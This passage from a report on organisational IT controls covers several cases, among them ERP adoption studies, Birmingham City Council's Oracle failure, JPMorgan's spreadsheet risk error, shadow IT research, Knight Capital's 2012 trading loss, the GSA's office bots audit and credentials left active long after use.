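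Widyaningdyah and Ezra (2020), in *Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Support For Internal Control Effectiveness*, repeated Morris's comparison using 240 companies on the Indonesian stock exchange, half of which had ERP. Three of the 120 ERP companies reported general control weaknesses, against 15 of the 120 others. Eleven ERP companies and 19 others reported weaknesses in specific parts of the accounts, but this gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the companies. They suggest that companies had not fully used the control features in their ERP systems, which is plausible, but they inferred this from the weak result. Making a loss was more closely associated with both kinds of weakness than lacking ERP was, which again suggests that a company's general health matters a great deal.

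The evidence is less favourable for the period around installation. Morris's companies had installed their systems by 2003, so most had had time to settle in before their auditors first reported under section 404. Heese and Pacelli cite a 2008 study by Brazel and Dang, who found that ERP adoption increased discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Researchers often treat large discretionary accruals as a sign of less reliable accounts. The increase was partly because companies cut back their traditional controls when they installed ERP. Both results could be right if companies remove the old checks on the day of the switch and take a few years to get the new ones working. Sambhara (2015), in *Risks, Controls and Business Value of IT-Enabled Interfirm and Intrafirm Processes*, also describes the record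 of accounting systems as uneven, with some companies gaining better control and others little or nothing.

### Birmingham City Council

The recent experience of Birmingham City Council, the largest local authority in England, shows how badly the switch can go, although the council is not subject to Sarbanes-Oxley. It had run finance, purchasing, HR and payroll on SAP since 1999 and had customised the system over the years. SAP then announced that it would stop supporting that version, and in July 2019 the council decided to replace it with Oracle Fusion, a cloud-based ERP system.

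Computer Weekly's *Auditor*, an article on the auditor's later findings, describes a business case with projected savings of £10.9m over nine years. The council planned to adopt Oracle's standard processes but instead adapted Oracle to its own, much as Norsk Hydro had adapted SAP. It also ended its contract with Capita, which hosted its SAP system, and moved most IT work to an in-house team, including more than 300 former Capita staff, most of whom were not Oracle specialists.

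The council's customisations included bank reconciliation, the job of matching each amount in its bank account with an entry in its books. If a resident pays £150 of council tax and the match fails, the council has the money but doesn't know whose bill it was for. According to Data Center Dynamics, people had known about a problem with bank files up to three years before the launch. The suggested workaround required either a lot of manual work or an add-on from Evosys, which was installing the system.

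The council went live with Oracle in April 2022, and the customised reconciliation module failed. The Register's *Birmingham council faces £216.5M loss over Oracle debacle* (2024) also reports that the council spent about 18 months without an adequate audit trail or fraud detection. During that time, an investigator trying to find out who had changed a supplier's bank details might have had no reliable record to consult. This made theft much harder to rule out, though it isn't evidence that anyone stole money.

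The reconciliation failure affected tens of thousands of cash transactions, according to a summary by the University of Sheffield, and staff had to sort out the accounts by hand. By April 2024, manual bank reconciliation was believed to be costing £250,000 a month, according to Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation*. The business case had promised savings of £788,000 in 2023/24, enough to pay for just over three months of this work. Several disabled residents had also fallen into debt because benefit payments had not reached them, according to a November 2022 local news report cited by Data Center Dynamics.

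In February 2025 the council's external auditor, Grant Thornton, issued a 66-page report. It found that the people who decided to go live had not properly understood the risk, and that the council had been unable to control its finances adequately from the start of 2022/23 into 2024/25. Staff were not ready to use the system, and turnover was high among senior officers and the people running the project. Oversight by councillors and ownership by senior officers had been "absent or ineffective", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*, and officers either did not welcome bad news or felt uncomfortable passing it on. Mark Stocks, who led the audit, told councillors that "Nobody took ownership", Computer Weekly reported.

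The council lost track of its money in a system that everyone knew about. The system had a steering committee, a budget and several firms of consultants. An inventory would have listed it correctly, probably with a senior officer's name beside it, but would not have shown that the officer had no effective control over it.

### The cost and the financial crisis

Published figures for the cost of Birmingham City Council's ERP project differ mostly because they cover different things. *Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m* reports the auditor's total of about £109m, which includes the cost of fixing the system, against an original £19m. That total is the most useful for comparing the project with its budget. *Auditor's report highlights failings in Birmingham City Council ERP programme* gives £38m for going live alone. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle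 Fusion deployment went live* puts spending at £171m and mentions estimates of up to £200m once all the repairs are complete. The Register's £216.5m is a projected loss up to April 2026.

The council chose to reinstall Oracle rather than return to SAP. In February 2025 the auditor expected the council to have no functioning finance system until at least 2026. By 30 November 2026, Novaknown's blog post *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) put the cost at £128.1m, or 6.4 times the plan. Oracle had won a £9.987m consulting contract to help rescue the system. Neither figure shows that the second attempt has restored control. That would take an auditor's finding that the council can account for its cash without large amounts of manual work.

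People also disagree about how much the Oracle system contributed to the council's financial crisis. In September 2023 the council issued a section 114 notice, in effect declaring itself bankrupt. The council and the responsible government minister mainly blamed a £760m liability for equal pay claims. In a report that three trade unions commissioned from the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab, Brackley and Leaver (2024) argue that the council disclosed this liability prematurely and may have overstated it. They argue that it drew attention away from the Oracle project and from years of tight budgets and rising demand for services. Grant Thornton (2024), the council's auditor, replied that the report was significantly inaccurate and misleading about the firm's role, and said confidentiality prevented it from sharing all the facts. In its 2025 findings, Grant Thornton calls the Oracle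 failure a "contributory factor" in the council's financial position, but not a fundamental one.

Both sides had interests at stake, since the unions' members stood to lose jobs in the cuts that followed and the auditor was defending its own work. The £90m of extra cost is much less than £760m, but that comparison favours the auditor's view only if the £760m figure was roughly right, and a council with unreliable accounts is badly placed to find out. We can't settle the question from the published figures. It is much clearer that the council lost control of its accounts, since Grant Thornton and its critics agree that the system failed.

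### Why an outside auditor was not enough

Birmingham's external auditor, Grant Thornton, formally recommended in September 2023 that the council set a date for making the system "safe and compliant", and said the work should be finished by 30 November that year, according to Computer Weekly. The work was still unfinished in 2025. The same article quotes a complaint that senior officers had not been responding to the auditor's team, and that the auditor should have acted more forcefully. Grant Thornton eventually used its power to publish a report in the public interest. Birmingham City Council's *Notice of Public Interest Report* (2025) shows that the council then had to let anyone inspect the report and to consider it at a meeting on 11 March 2025, almost three years after the launch.

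By comparison, section 404 gives managers more reason to cooperate. They know that the auditor will test the controls every year and publish any material weakness, and section 302 requires them to personally sign a statement about the controls. The 1977 law required much the same controls without these consequences, and companies disclosed far less about them. More disclosure doesn't necessarily mean better control, and the studies don't isolate how much the outside test contributed. But together with the Indonesian and Birmingham cases, they support the modest conclusion that built-in controls help if someone turns them on, tests them and has to answer to an outsider for the result.

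Grant Thornton made its formal recommendation 17 months after launch, when the council had already spent a full financial year on the new system. An auditor can insist on a proper audit trail from then on, but it can't recover entries that the system never recorded.

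## Spreadsheets, cloud services and shadow IT, 2003 to 2020

Many of the spreadsheets and online services that teams set up for themselves fall outside section 404 audits, even when companies use them to make important decisions.

### JPMorgan's risk spreadsheets

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The Chief Investment Office, the unit that held them, measured its risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio will lose over a set period, such as a day, at a given confidence level, such as 95%. That January the unit exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, and its reported risk immediately appeared to fall by half, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014).

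The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data from one and paste it into the next. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes this account from the bank's own investigation. The bank's model reviewers noticed the copying and pasting before the model went into use. They approved the model anyway and said the unit should automate the process, but the unit never did.

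After the losses, the reviewers found several errors, including one in a formula that measured how much a rate had changed. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every change looked half as big as it should have. For a rise from 4% to 6%, the formula gave 0.2 instead of 0.4. The bank concluded in its report that this probably halved the model's measure of volatility and lowered VaR. It went back to its old model.

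Kwak argues that if the spreadsheet had doubled the reported risk instead of lowering it, the bank would have caught the error. The unit could not have placed such large bets, and its analysts would have gone through the model to find out why. People have no reason to look for an error that doesn't get in their way. This is only an argument, but it seems right, and it applies to the refund agent too, since customers who receive too much money complain less than customers who receive none.

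A professional programmer could have made the same mistake in a properly built system, but spreadsheets make such mistakes harder to find because, as Kwak points out, they keep no audit trail, are hard to test, and let someone type over a number without realising it. The bank's reviewers had examined and approved the model, so it was not shadow IT in the strict sense. The bank's mistake was to let the unit use the model without checking that anyone had followed the reviewers' advice.

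### Why teams go around the IT department

Most shadow IT starts in ordinary ways. In one documented case, a marketing team needed to track participants at an upcoming exhibition and knew the IT department could not supply a system in time. The team signed up for an online service, adapted it, and used spreadsheets to move data in and out. IT managers found out later and were only moderately worried.

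In a literature review by Klotz and colleagues, 21% of the works discussed slow delivery by the IT department as a cause of shadow IT. Often the problem is how the department ranks requests. A small request from one team competes with projects that affect the whole company, so it can be passed over every time, even if the IT department is efficient.

Poor fit appears more often. Shortcomings in the official systems, like those of PeopleSoft at Central Queensland University, come up in 41% of the works. A poor relationship between business teams and the IT department also comes up in 41%, and some works discuss both. For example, IT staff may not understand a team's work, or may demand extensive documentation for a small pilot project.

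It has also become easier for a team to get software without help. Cloud services and simple development tools require less technical skill, and more employees have some technical skill. Renting software costs little at the start. A manager who might have needed approval to buy a server in 2003 could later pay a small monthly fee for an online service from the team's budget.

The barriers to shadow IT are often weak. Klotz and colleagues cite a study by Silic and Back in which four of nine organisations had no IT policy that covered it. Where a policy exists, staff may not know about it. Dittes and colleagues, also cited in the review, found that 80% of employees who violated IT standards didn't know they were doing so. The IT department may not have known what these employees were using, even though they weren't trying to hide it.

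The percentages from the review measure how often researchers wrote about a cause, which may differ from how often it led someone to set up a shadow system. People who built their own tool are also likely to tell an interviewer that the official one was bad. Haag and colleagues made a more useful comparison, between people who used shadow systems and people who did not. Both groups considered the official system about equally useful. Haag and colleagues concluded that improving it would probably not stop people from using shadow systems. Poor fit may still be a cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. Some people copy their colleagues, and others think they will do their job better with a different tool.

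### What teams gain

In the review by Klotz and colleagues, productivity gains appear in 33% of the works, exactly as many as mention security and privacy risks.

| Benefit | Share of works | Risk | Share of works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | 33% | Weak security or privacy | 33% |
| More innovation | 25% | Poor integration or inconsistent data | 28% |
| More flexibility | 16% | Duplication and inefficiency | 26% |
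| More satisfied users or customers | 11% | Loss of control | 22% |
| Better collaboration | 9% | Dependence on a few people | 15% |

Some of the benefits are substantial. At one company, employees built a web platform that sales representatives and engineers used for construction drawings, order schedules and calculations. There is also some evidence that people perform better with software they developed themselves than with software others developed. That could be because they designed it around their own work, or because they know it better.

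The team gets most of these benefits, while other people often bear the risks. If a sales team's unapproved customer list leaks, the company's lawyers and security staff have to deal with it. A team can therefore make a decision that is sensible for itself but bad for the company, and an IT department can block a tool whose benefits it never sees.

### Good and bad cases, according to IT managers

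Between July 2016 and June 2017, researchers interviewed 29 senior managers, most of them chief information officers, and asked them for good and bad examples of IT run by business teams. Almost all the companies were in the European Union or Switzerland, and most were in German-speaking countries. The interviews produced 42 usable cases, some of them individual systems and others general arrangements, such as a rule about which systems a team could run.

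The researchers marked each case yes or no on four conditions. It was "aligned" if the team had the IT department's agreement, generally with some division of the work. It was "local" if it served one team's needs or had few links to other systems. It was "simple" if it was small or low-risk, and "volatile" if it was temporary or experimental. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that consistently go with an outcome. Ten of the 16 possible combinations occurred.

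| Agreed with the IT department? | Other conditions | Cases | Judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Local | 25 | 25 |
| Yes | Not local, simple, permanent | 2 | 2 |
| No | Local, simple, temporary | 1 | 1 |
| No | Local, complex, permanent | 3 | 1 |
| No | Local, simple, permanent | 3 | 0 |
| No | Not local, permanent | 8 | 0 |

Managers judged all 27 agreed cases good and 13 of the other 15 bad. One of the two exceptions began when a business team asked the IT department for a system to support a large customer project. The department proposed a custom application fully connected to the ERP system, but the team considered this too slow and expensive and bought a simple cloud service with a tablet app instead. The IT department took three months to notice. The service required some extra manual work but was good enough for as long as the project lasted.

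The bad cases included much bigger projects. At the same company, the head of a business unit hired an outside vendor to build a system for a core process, partly to avoid discussing security and integration with the IT department. The project failed after a year and a half and lost several million euros. The IT department then needed another year to fix the system.

Two of the three simple, local, permanent systems caused trouble in much the way the refund agent could, though all three look harmless. At one company, an employee built a program that his office came to depend on. He added a time lock before he left, then demanded money for continued support. At another company, a program stopped working after its author left. Nobody had the source code or any documentation, so the company had to rebuild it completely.

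These results are good evidence for involving the IT department, though weaker than 27 out of 27 suggests. The managers decided which cases counted as good, and IT managers may well favor projects that consulted their department. The researchers had no independent measure of costs or errors. They also asked for both good and bad examples, so the totals don't show how often IT run by business teams succeeds. None of the 42 cases was a complex system with many links that a business team ran with the IT department's agreement, so we don't know whether agreement would be enough for such systems.

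### What happens after discovery

Organisations often discover shadow IT after a reorganisation, a large IT project, or a malfunction that forces the team using it to ask the IT department for help. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) draws on interviews with 35 people from different industries and jobs who had experience of shadow IT, and on profiles of 27 systems that organisations had discovered. It distinguishes four outcomes: the system is phased out without a replacement, replaced, kept under the IT department, or kept under the business team.

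They found six combinations of circumstances that led to these outcomes. Technical and social deficiencies together determined which systems an organisation would phase out or replace. A technical deficiency might be an outdated database or a connection to other systems that is hard to fix. A social deficiency might be dependence on one employee who is about to retire, and even clear documentation only partly makes up for losing that person. So even a system that works well today can have a poor chance of being kept once the organisation discovers it.

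Fürstenau and colleagues found that who ran a surviving system depended on how widely people used it, how important its task was, how strict the organisation's IT policies were, and whether the business team and the IT department trusted each other. Trust matters because a team is unlikely to hand over a system it values if it expects the IT department to neglect it or close it down.

### Systems that other systems depend on

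Wide use also makes a system harder to remove. In earlier work (2014), Fürstenau and Rothe proposed telling good shadow systems from bad ones by how deeply they are embedded among an organisation's other systems. For example, while only the buyer at the pump manufacturer uses her spreadsheet of corrected delivery dates, a wrong date wastes an hour of her time. Once the production planner links his workbook to hers, the same mistake can leave a production line without parts. If the sales team then uses the planner's schedule to promise delivery dates, the mistake can also reach customers, and the sales team may never have heard of the buyer's file.

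A file's size is therefore a poor guide to its risk. A spreadsheet with 50 rows that feeds three other systems may need more attention than a large database that only its owner reads. The risk can also grow while the file stays the same. If the company registered the buyer's spreadsheet as a personal list in January and the planner linked to it in March, the register entry would still describe the file correctly but would badly understate what could go wrong.

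The company can't delete the file either without first finding everyone who depends on it. The IT managers' cases fit this view. Of the 29 good cases, 27 were local, and the other two were cloud-based customer systems for which an outside provider handled much of the technical work.

### Who gets to describe shadow IT

All of this research relies on systems that somebody noticed or was willing to discuss. Researchers can't draw a random sample to measure how common or harmful shadow IT is, because nobody has a list of hidden systems. If malfunctions expose many of these systems, the known ones may be worse than average. But someone who uses a hidden system to commit fraud has a strong reason to keep it hidden, so some of the worst could also be missing from the research.

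Findings about shadow IT also depend on whom researchers ask. Klotz and colleagues describe a study of cloud services by Khalil and colleagues in which all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about security. The business managers mentioned benefits 19 times and threats six times, while the IT managers mentioned benefits nine times and threats 25 times. IT managers may understand the threats better, and business managers the benefits. A study that interviews mainly IT managers will probably make shadow IT look more dangerous and less useful than one that interviews the people who use it.

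The researchers who interviewed the 29 managers defend asking chief information officers by arguing that most shadow systems eventually come to light. That is possible, but a chief information officer would never hear about a spreadsheet that someone used for five years and then quietly abandoned. Klotz and colleagues also report that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have.

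### Banning, registering and sharing the work

Banning shadow IT may be reasonable for critical processes and in highly regulated businesses, but Klotz and colleagues caution that prohibitions may have limited effects and that a complete ban can reduce employees' motivation and willingness to innovate. Staff may be unaware of a ban or may find ways around technical monitoring. A ban also gives people a reason not to ask the IT department for help, and those requests are one way the department learns that a system exists.

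Registering systems is less drastic. The IT department can scan laptops for installed software, look through help desk requests, or survey employees, and then record what it finds. Employees are more likely to come forward if they expect support, according to the review. From a register, the organisation can learn that a system exists and whom to ask about it. But someone still has to write the missing documentation and train a second person to run the system, and registration would not have corrected JPMorgan's formula.

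Turning shadow IT into business-managed IT goes further, because the IT department and the business team have to agree who does what. Typically the IT department provides the servers or development platform and handles security, while the business team decides what the system should do and often builds it. At one company in the interviews, certain employees could read a central database, write their own queries and analyse the results in their own spreadsheets, but they had to involve the IT department to send data back to the database.

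This arrangement can keep the benefits. Another company's customer system began as shadow IT, and the IT department later approved and improved it, and connected it properly to other systems. Business teams then created their own reports and workflows in it, with professional support. The company released changes to this system 12 times a month, compared with two or three times a year for its SAP system.

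Research has moved in the same direction. Klotz and colleagues found that 68% of the works published since 2016 discussed how to manage known systems run by business teams, up from 33% of earlier works. Business-managed IT is the best supported of the three responses, though much of that support is IT managers' opinions. It also takes up the IT department's time, and teams often built their own systems because the department had too little time to help them. A department with a long queue of requests may find a ban or a one-off clean-up much easier.

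Researchers who studied a savings bank found a cycle in which central clean-ups removed shadow systems and new ones then appeared. This is only one bank, but the cycle is easy to understand given the causes of shadow IT. After a clean-up, the team still has the same work to do but has lost the tool it used. If the official system is still slow or awkward, someone will probably build another spreadsheet, and a list of systems made during the clean-up will soon be out of date.

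## Trading programs, office bots and stored credentials, 2012 to 2025

The error in JPMorgan's risk spreadsheet did damage only when people relied on the spreadsheet to make trades. Some programs of the same period made trades, changed records or sent emails without waiting for a person to approve each step. These programs are more like AI agents than a spreadsheet is, although they followed fixed rules.

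### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs flooded the market with unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

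The program was a router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It had to count the shares it had bought so it would stop at 1,000.

Knight stopped using Power Peg, a feature of the router, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting function to a different part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept buying after an order was complete if anything had switched it on.

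In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with the flag set ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

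Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them.

Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The unwanted positions eventually totalled more than 3,000 times that limit.

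Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Knight knew that it had a router called SMARS, but not that a feature it had abandoned nine years earlier could still trade. A list of programs with one line for SMARS would not have helped much, and Knight's own list was incomplete. Its compliance department had begun a written description of the firm's systems and controls in 2011 and was still adding an important trading desk in July 2012. The department's first assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it was poorly suited to finding missing ones.

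Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask what would stop its other systems from sending bad orders.

### The controls on trading programs

The SEC had already addressed this danger in its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, which required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset financial limits. Each broker's chief executive had to certify every year that the controls complied. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the loss, but because of a drafting error he didn't notice, it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, which WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations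 with SEC* describes as the first enforcement action under the rule.

European rules for trading firms are much more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the UK kept after leaving the European Union, requires firms to block orders whose price, value or size falls outside set limits. Limits on individual orders would not have been enough at Knight, where the average trade was only about 100 shares. But the regulation also requires the trading system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

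Where a firm puts these limits matters. Power Peg depended on a counter inside the router, and Knight's programmers accidentally disabled that counter while changing something else. Most of Knight's other controls checked orders before they reached the router, so they couldn't catch orders the router created. A separate check at the last computer before the exchange can block a bad order even if nobody understands what went wrong in the trading program.

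Firms must also have a stop function, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel any or all of their orders that have not yet become trades. To cancel only some orders, a firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each one. A stop function for AI agents would need similar records. A stop function would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute the router ran, so a firm also has to notice the problem quickly. The regulation requires alerts within five seconds and requires both the trader and independent risk staff to watch the trading as it happens.

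The regulation also requires that someone chosen by senior management review any important software change before it goes live, and that the firm record who made the change and who approved it.

The firm must then review its algorithms, its controls and its arrangements for approving changes every year. Risk management staff write a report on the review, internal auditors check it if the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. The firm must fix any problems listed in the report. The review also includes a stress test at twice the highest volume of trades and messages from the previous six months.

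### What the UK regulator found in 2025

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, were following these rules. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate controls that checked orders before they went to market. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

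Most of the firms also had complete inventories of their algorithms. The better inventories described what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it, who could operate it and which markets it traded in. This is the best record of oversight in any of the rollouts so far, and an improvement on 2018, when the FCA found that some firms "lacked a suitable process" even to identify their algorithmic trading, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA flags algorithmic trading concerns*.

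The firms were weaker on responsibility. Some inventories did not name the people who could operate an algorithm. At some firms nobody had clearly defined who owned the controls on orders, and some compliance staff did not understand those controls well. Some firms that used another company's algorithms did not understand well how that company had developed them. The FCA required two of the ten firms to formally attest to their progress, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom of information request.

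The FCA looked at only ten firms, and it worked from the firms' own assessments, further data and meetings. It could easily have missed an algorithm that a firm had forgotten as completely as Knight had forgotten Power Peg.

On 2 November 2026 the FCA published findings for wholesale banks, and *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) lists trading controls and asset inventories among the main topics. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that failures at banks had led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions.

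Trading firms probably do better than most organisations because a regulator tells them exactly which controls to have and checks on them, and because a bad algorithm can quickly cost them their own money. Their checks are also easier to place, since every order has to leave through a connection to a trading venue. Office software has no single exit like this, so a program that updates a customer's address in one system and emails a contract from another may never pass through a common checkpoint.

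### Office bots at the General Services Administration

The US General Services Administration (GSA) manages buildings and purchasing for other federal agencies. In 2018 it began using office bots, a practice known as robotic process automation (RPA). A bot might sign in to a finance system, copy figures, put them in a form and email the result. By December 2022 GSA had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones.

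GSA was careful about starting bots. Its *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023) requires a bot's builders to submit a description of the process, a privacy assessment and a video of the bot at work. Security staff then enter the bot in an inventory and decide whether to approve it. Bots can use AI only as an exception, with extra approval.

GSA also set up the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network to help other agencies use bots, which grew to more than 1,400 members. In 2020 the network published *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs*, which recommended robust monitoring, so GSA very likely knew what good control of bots looked like.

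GSA's independent Office of Inspector General examined the program between October 2022 and March 2024. Its report, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), describes large gaps between GSA's rules and its practice.

| What GSA's rules required | What the auditors found | What GSA did during the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring to detect a bot using more data than it should | GSA never developed the ability to do it | Deleted the requirement |
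| Weekly reviews of bot logs | The reviewers had no access to the logs | Deleted the requirement |
| A full annual review of each bot | GSA did not complete the reviews | Deleted the requirement |
| Security plans that cover the bots using each system | None of 16 plans met the requirement | Made the updates optional |
| Prompt action when people no longer need access | Access ended late for 55 of 56 people who had run retired bots | Introduced a 30-day process for them |

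The weekly log reviews are the clearest example. GSA assigned custodians, the employees who run the bots, to review the logs for errors in what each bot had done, but never gave them access to the logs. The policy the auditors tested was in force from March 2020 to February 2023, so for nearly three years GSA had a weekly control that no custodian could perform. A manager who asked to see a single completed review would have discovered the problem.

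Managers of the bot program told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. They may have been right. A rule that nobody can follow gives a false impression of safety, and deleting it at least makes the policy more accurate. The inspector general objected that GSA deleted the rules as auditors pointed out that it was breaking them, without first working out which controls the bots needed.

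The revised policy still has a section called "Bot Annual Review", but the yearly work it requires mainly concerns privacy documents. The policy also asks developers of some bots to record, where practical, how long a bot should normally run and how many files it should normally read. These figures would be a good basis for monitoring, but GSA had just removed monitoring from the policy.

### Bots missing from the security plans

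A system security plan describes how an agency protects one of its computer systems, including every connection to it. Suppose a bot copies data from a payroll system every night. The bot team lists the bot in its inventory, but the payroll system's managers work from their security plan. If the plan doesn't mention the bot, they may test the system's security without considering the bot, or change a screen it relies on.

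The auditors chose 20 active bots and reviewed the plans for the 16 systems those bots used. Seven plans did not mention bots. Ten failed to list and authorise the machine accounts (GSA calls them "non-person entities") that could log in to the system. GSA therefore had a list of its bots, but the plans for the systems they used often had no matching record.

The auditors chose the bots by judgement and warn against projecting the results to all of GSA's systems. But bots used only 21 of those systems, so even if the five plans outside the sample were perfect, at least three-quarters of the 21 plans failed the requirement and at least a third did not mention bots.

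The worst figure is slightly less clear because in March 2020 GSA stopped requiring updates to security plans for "simple" bots, those for which every answer on a risk questionnaire was no. The auditors do not divide their sample into simple and complex bots, so GSA may have allowed some of the missing updates. The change doesn't excuse leaving machine accounts out of the plans, because a separate GSA policy on access required plans to cover them.

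Nobody had clear responsibility for closing the gap. The people in charge of each system had to update its plan, and the bot program had to make sure they did. Security staff for the bot program said that checking for the updates was beyond their responsibilities, resources and authority. The agency's chief information security officer and the program's security manager later agreed that the program should at least track the updates.

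### Access that outlasted the bots

GSA had assigned 56 custodians to its 24 retired bots. Seven custodians of a bot that handled social security numbers and similar personal data kept their access for almost ten months after the bot retired. Eight custodians still had access to a retired bot when the auditors checked, and GSA then promptly removed their access.

The developers' access was a bigger problem. According to the program's director, GSA had not removed any developer's access to any retired bot or to the systems the bot had used. There were 13 of these developers, and the systems held financial, procurement and personal information. The director explained that nobody setting up the program had thought about how to retire a bot. The new 30-day process did not cover developers either.

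GSA agreed with all seven of the inspector general's recommendations but disputed part of the finding. It said the 14-day deadline in its access policy applies to telling account managers that someone no longer needs an account, not to removing the account. This seems to be a fair reading of the rule as the auditors quote it, and it makes the figure of 55 out of 56 weaker evidence of broken rules. But the distinction does little to explain a ten-month delay. GSA also said it disabled retired bots promptly, which would reduce the risk from the bots but not from a person's remaining access to the underlying data.

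GSA also said its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed, because a bot could delete data only if someone had programmed it to. This is weak reassurance, since Knight's router also did only what it was programmed to do. The inspector general replied that the report mentioned the danger of mass deletion as background, drawn from the federal guidance on bots. The auditors do not report that any GSA bot caused such damage or that anyone misused the leftover access.

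GSA promised to restore the requirement to cover bots in security plans. The GSA Office of Inspector General lists four of its seven recommendations as open. GSA has completed the three that involved making the plans part of the approval process, having system owners consider their security controls, and creating a process to remove access. The open ones are for GSA to assess the whole policy, enforce it, and review the plans for systems that bots already use. GSA has apparently found it easier to write procedures for future bots than to check the existing ones.

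The auditors had also found in 2023 that GSA could not support its claim that bots saved more than 240,000 hours of work a year, because it had not verified the savings with the bots' users. It did not track what each bot cost either. Deciding which bots to retire is difficult without this information.

The audit covers only one agency, but GSA was in many ways a favourable case because it had a central team, an approval process and an inventory. It could list its bots but was much less able to say what they were doing or who could still use the retired ones.

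### How stored credentials outlive their purpose

Some of GSA's bots logged in to other systems with a custodian's own login, and the password was stored on the computer, where any program running as that custodian could reach it. The others had their own machine accounts, whose passwords changed frequently. Bots that needed the same permissions could share a machine account. Sharing saves work but makes it harder to tell which bot did what, or whether it is safe to close the account when one bot is retired.

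Many programs log in to other computers with keys instead of passwords. With Secure Shell (SSH), a common way to do this, the program keeps a private key and the other computer keeps a list of the matching public keys it will accept. Suppose an administrator sets up a job that copies payroll data to another server every night, and adds the job's public key to that server's list. Four years later the company changes its payroll provider and deletes the job. If nobody removes the key from the list, anyone with a copy of the private key can still log in.

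An ordinary SSH key has no expiry date, so someone has to decide to remove it. An administrator who finds an old key may not know what it does. It is reasonable to leave the key in place, because removing it could stop the payroll and keeping it causes no immediate trouble. But if every administrator does this, the company accumulates keys that nobody can explain.

NIST published guidance on this problem in *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (2015), by Ylonen, Turner and colleagues. They write that organisations had largely ignored the security of SSH key access, even though programs often used it with very high privileges. They recommend that organisations list their keys, find an owner for each, remove those that nobody needs, and limit what the rest can do. Ylonen and Turner worked for companies that sold key-management products, so they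 had an interest in drawing attention to the problem. Their explanation of how keys pile up is still convincing, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

A breach at Microsoft showed how much access an old test system can retain. In January 2024 Microsoft discovered that hackers working for the Russian state had been reading some employees' email, including that of senior leaders and security and legal staff. *Midnight Blizzard*, Microsoft's guidance to other organisations that month, explained that the hackers had taken over an old test account and found an old test application with elevated access to the company's main corporate environment. They used that access to give themselves permission to read mailboxes.

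An application built for testing has no obvious need for such access. The test account also lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Microsoft probably didn't lack the expertise to prevent this, since it sells identity software and has a large security staff. A list of the company's important production systems might have left out the test application. To find it, someone would have had to check which applications had access to the corporate environment.

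Drift, Salesloft's chat tool for company websites, was still in use when its tokens were stolen in August 2025. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Each connection used a token, a credential that let Drift access the company's Salesforce data without a password. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), reported that hackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August.

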